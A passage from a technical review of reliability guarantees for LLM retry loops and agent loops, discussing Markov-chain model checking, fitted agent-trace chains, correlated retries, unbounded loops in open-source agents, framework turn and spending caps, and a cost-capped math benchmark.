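*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) also explores a model's likely outputs, but it builds a complete Markov chain and passes it to an ordinary model checker. At each position, the tool LLMCHECKER keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state. The user can then ask any question that the temporal logic PCTL can express, such as how likely the text is to become toxic at some point.

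Gross and colleagues present the answers as exact for this restricted process. For a retry loop, we can also read them as bounds on the full model. If we count the terminal state as a failure, the computed probability of reaching an accepted response is a lower bound on p, because the discarded texts could only raise that probability. Counting the terminal state as a success gives an upper bound.

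One experiment measured how likely two models were to continue the opening of *Lolita* with text close to the original. With α = 0.9, at most five tokens per position and five positions, the probability was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B. If a loop ran until Gemma-7B produced such a continuation, the bound of 0.33 would guarantee a 99 percent chance of success within twelve attempts.

The same cut at every position discards more and more probability as the text grows. With α = 0.8, the process may keep only 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, of the probability after five tokens. With α = 0.9, it may keep less than a billionth after 200 tokens. BEAVER avoids some of this loss by working first on whichever text is most probable overall, so it can follow one likely response to the end before it examines unlikely openings.

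LLMCHECKER is also slow on models that spread their probability widely. To check five tokens after "The player won because", it built about 255,000 states for Mistral-7B and took more than 13 hours. The same settings produced only 94 states for Gemma-7B. The longest outputs in either tool's experiments had ten tokens, far fewer than a typical program.

### Fitting a Markov chain to an agent's runs

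In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) propose estimating a Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent that plans, calls tools and reacts to errors. Their program, TraceToChain, describes each recorded step by features such as the tool it used and whether it returned an error. It groups similar steps into states, such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and counts how often each state leads to every other state, to success or to final failure.

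Let Q be the matrix of estimated probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and let R be the list of probabilities of going from each state straight to success. An agent that starts in state s succeeds within d steps with probability

e_s (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) R,

where I is the identity matrix and e_s picks out the row for the starting state. The term with Q^t covers runs that spend t steps moving between unfinished states and then succeed. The formula gives exactly the number that a deadline requires, and an operator can evaluate it for any d without running the agent again.

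It is an estimate, however, and it can look better founded than it is because Tran-Truong and Le add one to every count, which gives a positive probability even to transitions they never observed. Suppose an agent has only one state, and 100 recorded runs all fail after one step. The fitted chain then has an eventual success probability of 1/102. If this were correct, the agent would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success in 468 runs, although it has never succeeded. The method also reports uncertainty intervals, and here the 95 percent interval for success at a single step would start at about 0.00025, but that figure also comes from the added count, since no success was observed.

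Tran-Truong and Le use a fitted chain only if it passes two tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how long successful runs took with the times the chain predicts. The other test uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, to check whether the data are better described by a chain whose next state depends on the last two states than by one whose next state depends only on the current state. Both tests are needed. On 15 data sets they generated from a process with two-step memory, the timing test never rejected the simpler chain, but the memory test always did. Together, the tests accepted the simpler chain for all 30 data sets generated with one-step memory.

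The timing test uses only successful runs, so it can't detect a chain that predicts the right durations but the wrong share of successes. The paper's main experiment compares the whole predicted success curve with the observed one. For each of seven agent frameworks, the researchers fitted a chain to 200 runs and checked its predictions against 200 others. The largest gap between predicted and observed success was 5.3 percentage points, and the chain passed the timing test every time.

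But a program, not an agent, generated these runs from Markov chains whose states imitate those of real frameworks. Tran-Truong and Le say that the experiment doesn't prove that real agents behave this way, and they leave tests on real records, such as those from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to future work. Even under these favourable conditions, an error of five points is too large to support a 99 percent guarantee, though some of that error is random variation in the 200 test runs.

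### When a failed attempt affects the next one

A lower bound on the first attempt's success probability doesn't cover later attempts if the agent keeps its failures in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) studies a simple model of this effect, in which an attempt succeeds only if all of its T tool calls succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ in every attempt after a failure. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T.

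The agent fails k times in a row if the first attempt fails and the next k − 1 do too. Hence

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(k−1).

If p₁ = p₀, this is the usual formula for independent attempts.

Yang applies the formula to results that the company Verdent published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. The agent solved 76.1 percent at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If attempts were independent and each had a success probability of 0.761, the agent would have solved 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6 percent, within three. Yang's formula matches the reported 81.2 percent if p₁ is about 0.113.

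The difference matters when the agent has a deadline. Four independent attempts would be enough for a 99 percent chance of success, but with p₁ = 0.113 the agent needs 28.

The calculation is correct and shows that the constant-p model is badly wrong for these data. But it provides almost no evidence that earlier failures caused the shortfall. Yang chose p₁ to fit the only figure for three attempts, so the reported fitting error of less than 0.001 was guaranteed.

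Differences between issues explain the same figures without any such effect. Suppose that, for 81.2 percent of the issues, each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.937, and that the agent can't solve the others. It would then solve 76.1 percent of all issues at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. Within ten attempts, it would solve about 92 percent under Yang's model but still 81.2 percent under this one.

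Yang's own comparison cases make the second explanation more plausible. Two other coding agents started each attempt afresh, so failed attempts couldn't affect later ones, yet they fell even further short of the prediction for independent attempts:

| Agent | First attempt | Later result | Prediction for constant p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdent | 76.1% | 81.2% within three | 98.6% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% within five | 86.7% |
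| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% within five | 79.0% |

Yang attributes the gaps for USEagent and OpenHands to differences in difficulty between issues, which the model leaves out. The issues Verdent attempted must also vary in difficulty. Yang also takes Verdent's description of "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" to mean that the failed attempts stayed in the context.

The paper's advice to clear the context before every retry therefore rests on its assumption that ε₁ is higher than ε₀. A direct test would take issues where the first attempt failed, randomly keep or clear the context, and compare second-attempt success rates. An operator who only wants a deadline for this agent could skip the question of causes. If the 500 issues were a random sample of future work, the observed success rate of 81.2 percent within three attempts would give a 95 percent lower confidence limit of about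 78 percent.

Yang also derives a rule for dividing a budget of tool calls between the length of an attempt and the number of attempts, but it should not guide the design of an agent, because the proof multiplies success probabilities where it should multiply failure probabilities. With a budget of 100 calls and a constant error rate of 12 percent, the rule gives ten attempts of ten calls each, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 96 percent. In the same model, at least one of 50 attempts of two calls each is almost certain to succeed.

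Dependence between attempts can also raise the chance of success. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), Arya, Mora and colleagues ask language models to write rules that steer a robot across a grid with obstacles. A model checker calculates whether the rules meet requirements such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.8. If they don't, the language model receives a report of the states where the robot is likely to fail and the rule responsible. This feedback led to more verified rules than independent restarts did. A later attempt may therefore be more likely to succeed than the first, so a lower bound on the first attempt's success probability may underestimate the agent's chance of success on later attempts.

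### Does the bound still hold after a change?

A lower bound applies only to the conditions under which it was obtained, so it may not hold for a different model or task. In the toxicity test of Wadhwa and colleagues, 142 of the 300 prompts were safe with Qwen3-4B, but none were with Qwen2.5-14B, an older and larger model from the same developer. Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 prompts in the toxicity test and on 103 in the insecure code test.

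Small changes to a prompt can also change the probability of an outcome, so a bound for one wording of a request doesn't cover a user who phrases it differently. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms in the prompt "The player won because", text that leaned towards male terms was much more probable for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock".

A change in temperature can remove the bound. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, choosing the right one with probability 0.48 and one particular wrong one with probability 0.52. At temperature 1, eleven attempts give a 99.9 percent chance of success. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds (0.48/0.52) to the tenth power, which reduces the probability of a right answer to about 0.31. At temperature 0, the model always gives the wrong answer, so the loop never succeeds.

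If only the mix of tasks changes, an operator may be able to keep part of the guarantee. Suppose an agent succeeds within its deadline on at least 99 percent of the tasks in one population, and at least 95 percent of its future tasks come from that population. Even if it fails on all the others, it succeeds with probability at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent. To calculate this bound, the operator needs an upper limit on the share of new tasks, which the old test can't provide.

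Arya and colleagues recheck the rules on every new map rather than rely on old results. In one example, rules written for three earlier maps reached a success probability of only 0.793 on a new one, just below the required 0.8. The system therefore prompted the language model for new rules, which reached 0.822. Across the grid worlds, rules written by language models passed on about 90 percent of maps that weren't used to write them. Checking stored rules was 15 to 103 times faster than calculating a new strategy for each map.

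These checks are possible because each map comes with a model of how the robot moves, including the probability that it slips. A coding agent has no such model of its next task. After an update to the language model, the agent's operator has to repeat the tests, which takes at least 299 runs for a 99 percent guarantee.

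## How are agent loops bounded in practice?

An operator without a reliable estimate of the success probability can still cap an agent's model calls, tokens, running time or spending. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops without an effective limit. They call such a loop an infinite agentic loop if it can keep repeating a costly action, such as a model call, or keep adding to the agent's stored data.

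Their program, IAL-Scan, analyses an agent's Python code without running it:

1. It lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits in the code. It also adds connections that the code doesn't show directly, because many agents rely on a framework, a library that calls tools and other agents on the programmer's behalf.
2. It combines these into a graph and looks for cycles, which are paths along which the agent can return to an earlier point.
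3. It keeps a cycle only if a run of the agent can reach it and if repeating it can make costly calls or enlarge the stored data.
4. It drops the cycle if a limit covers the repeated path.
5. GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, reviews the remaining cycles and filters out likely false alarms.

The first four steps left 340 cycles in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 cut these to 74. Hou and colleagues checked the 74 by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In the other six, they found a limit that the program had missed, such as a default of three iterations. The largest group is 17 retries without a limit. Another 16 are agents that can keep calling tools indefinitely, and 14 are conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

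### Infinite loops that stop with probability one

LiteRAG, an open-source project, contains one of the unlimited retries. Its code asks a language model for a plan inside two nested loops, which both repeat until a variable called "success" is true:

- The inner loop calls the model and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, the code ignores the error and calls the model again.
- Once a plan parses, the inner loop ends. A rejected plan sets "success" back to false, so the outer loop starts again and makes another call.

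Neither loop has a counter, a timeout or a token budget.

Suppose a reply parses with probability 0.9 and a parsed plan is acceptable half the time. Each call then succeeds with probability 0.45. The program makes about 2.2 calls on average and more than 20 in about six runs in a million. With a fixed prompt and full-softmax sampling, the program stops with probability one as long as some plan is acceptable.

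Hou and colleagues still call this loop infinite, because only the model's output can end it. IAL-Scan records such an exit but doesn't count it as a limit. The researchers ask whether the code forces the loop to stop, which is a question about sure termination.

The loop in an example assistant that NVIDIA published for developers is even less likely to run for long. It calls the model again only if the reply contains neither a tool call nor any text. A competent model rarely returns an empty reply, so the loop nearly always ends after one call. Each retry adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the prompt, so the prompt keeps growing.

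Some loops in the study might not stop with probability one, whatever the sampling method. In 28 of the 68 cases, a tool's result affects whether the agent tries again. If the tool has permanently failed, a better reply from the model may not help.

### Why use a limit that doesn't depend on the model?

The termination proof for LiteRAG's loop fails if someone sets the temperature to 0 or asks for something that no acceptable plan can achieve. A cap of ten calls would still end the loop in both cases, and a programmer could verify the cap by reading the code.

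The input may also come from someone hostile. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can't change the agent's code but can send it requests, documents and web addresses. Such an attacker can look for inputs on which the model almost always fails, so a success rate measured on ordinary requests offers no protection. If the agent makes at most ten calls per request and no call costs more than 50 cents, a request can't cost more than $5, whatever it contains. (The attacker can still send many requests.)

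A capped loop stops on some tasks that it would have solved later, but a failure after ten calls uses little compute, and the operator learns about it.

The study doesn't show that runaway loops are common, because the researchers read code and didn't measure how often the agents ran out of control. They list cost exhaustion as an impact of 65 of the 68 failures, but this is their judgement of what could happen. A project with a loop like LiteRAG's could run for years without trouble if its success probability stays high.

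The 47 projects are also only 0.7 percent of those searched. That share may be too low, since two other searches with language models found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Those searches covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a suspicious cycle, so they don't show how many failures it missed in the other 6,285. The share may also be small partly because frameworks supply default limits, which IAL-Scan accepts as bounds.

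### Limits in current frameworks

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs a loop that calls a model, carries out any tool calls the model requests and adds the results to the conversation. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the JavaScript version allows ten turns by default and throws an error at the limit. In the Python version, programmers can replace the error with a fallback answer, such as a message asking the user to narrow the request. OpenAI classifies reaching the turn limit as a runtime failure, unlike a planned pause for a person's approval.

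LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps and also has a default limit on steps. A run that uses them up ends with an error, according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*. Programmers can raise the limit, and the documentation's example sets it to 1,000. LangChain advises those who didn't expect many steps to look for an infinite loop, but notes that a complex graph may reach the default limit without any fault in the code.

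A limit on turns doesn't limit token use or spending. In OpenAI's *Runner*, a turn is one model call together with any tool calls that follow from it. Suppose the limit is ten turns and a tool returns a 100,000-token file on the first. If the file stays in the conversation, the model processes it on each of the nine remaining turns, for a total of 900,000 tokens.

LiteLLM, which passes agents' requests on to model providers, can limit spending directly. *Agent Iteration Budgets*, a page in its documentation, gives an example with limits of 25 model calls and $5 per session. Once a session exceeds either limit, LiteLLM refuses further calls with error 429 ("Too Many Requests"). It compares past spending with the budget before each call, so the last call can take the total over the limit. If calls run one at a time and none costs more than c dollars, a budget of B dollars keeps the total to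 at most B + c. Similarly, the documentation of Strands Agents, another framework, describes its token limits as soft caps because the framework checks them only between turns.

LiteLLM's limit counters expire after an hour by default, so a long session may get a new budget. Error 429 is also the usual signal for a temporary rate limit, which many programs handle by waiting and retrying. An agent that does this could wait until the counter expires and then resume spending.

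In OpenAI's JavaScript toolkit, a programmer can limit how long a run lasts by connecting a timer to the signal that cancels it. The Python version also supports timeouts for individual tools, which helps with a test suite that never finishes.

### When one loop contains another

A cap on an inner loop may leave the outer loop unlimited. Suppose a programmer repairs LiteRAG's inner loop by stopping the whole program after ten parsing failures in a row. Suppose also that replies still parse with probability 0.9, but no plan is ever acceptable. Each run of the inner loop reaches the cap with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, so the outer loop would repeat about ten billion times on average before the program stopped.

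The same problem arises when a second model evaluates an agent's answer and sends it back until the answer is good enough. Each call to the agent restarts the count of ten turns, so the total number of turns has no limit. A fallback answer can hide the problem, because the evaluator may reject "I couldn't finish" like any other bad answer and start the agent again.

A cap on the outer loop alone isn't enough either. LangGraph counts a graph's steps, but a step can contain its own retry loop, and the count doesn't advance while that loop runs. This may explain some of the 23 failures that Hou and colleagues found in LangGraph projects despite the framework's default limit.

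If each nested loop has its own cap, the caps multiply. Three nested loops with ten passes each allow 1,000 model calls, which may be far more than the programmer intended. It is safer to give the whole request one budget and subtract every model call from it, at any level. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that frameworks apply default budgets across the whole repeated path.

### Sure termination by a counter

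Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proves sure termination for a loop in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. The loop can stop early if the critic approves, if successive drafts stop changing in meaning, or if a quality score stops rising. It always halts within T_max rounds, for any input and any sequence of drafts, even one chosen by an adversary.

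The loop provably terminates because a counter goes up by one each round, and a final rule stops the loop once the counter reaches T_max, whatever the other rules decide. The proof doesn't use probability, so it holds however the model samples. Like any cap on attempts, it requires each round to finish.

In Shrivastava's simplified code, an instruction to continue after the first round comes before the counter check, so the code would allow two rounds when the cap is one. The paper's pseudocode avoids this by also limiting the surrounding loop to T_max rounds.

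An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that each revision was a contraction, meaning that revising any two drafts would bring them closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeated revision would then converge on a single final draft. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved that such a factor exists for a language model, and because the model's output varies between calls. In the experiments, the change from one draft to the next shrank on average, but it shrank at every round in only about 5 percent of runs.

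The theorem doesn't guarantee a good answer, since it would also hold for a model that wrote nonsense in every round. On 60 test questions, ending the loop once the answer's meaning stopped changing used 38 percent fewer tokens than always running six rounds, and the quality score hardly changed. Keeping the first draft used 86 percent fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. In this experiment, revision therefore had no measurable benefit, and the best cap may have been one round.

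Picking the best-scoring round for each question would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785. Some of that gain may be illusory, because the scores came from a noisy language-model judge and the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be too high.

### A success rate within a fixed budget

A cap is more informative when we know how often an agent succeeds within it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured this on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each of five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture. An attempt ended when the model proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, or when it had used $300 or 72 hours of working time.

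GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures within the budget, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models resolved none. With a $200 limit, Astra would have resolved none in these runs either, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. By contrast, the softmax argument applies equally to all five models.

OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom enforced the money limit using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that reached the nominal $300 had spent $545 to $572. The researchers later recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that had cost at most $300. This excluded a third solution, which had cost $405.

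The correction is imperfect because the model could check its remaining budget during the attempt. When the model had spent $300, the meter still showed about $140 left. The model might have worked differently if the meter had shown its true budget.

The researchers also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings:

| Attempts counted | Limit per attempt | Conjectures resolved | Total cost |
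|---|---|---|---|
| One per conjecture, corrected to the planned budget | $300 | 2 of 68 | about $20,000 |
| The same attempts as they actually ran | about $550 | 3 of 68 | about $37,000 |
| All attempts | varied | 5 of 68 | over $220,000 |

The first and last totals come from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. The middle total is calculated from 65 attempts that each cost $545 to $572, plus the three successful ones.

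Both 2 of 68 and 5 of 68 are accurate, but only the first can be compared across models, because the other four models had no extra attempts. The second comes from a search that used about eleven times the planned budget and didn't treat all the conjectures alike.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, from $300 per attempt and a 3 percent success rate. This figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes. If we treat the conjectures as a random sample of similar problems, the 95 percent lower limit on the success rate is about 0.5 percent, which would mean about $57,000 per solution.

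The estimate also averages over conjectures of very different difficulty. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 per attempt, and another in all four attempts. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others.

A conjecture can be solvable even if an agent fails to resolve it within its budget. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. So at least twelve conjectures that Astra had failed to resolve in the attempts reported in September have a proof or disproof.
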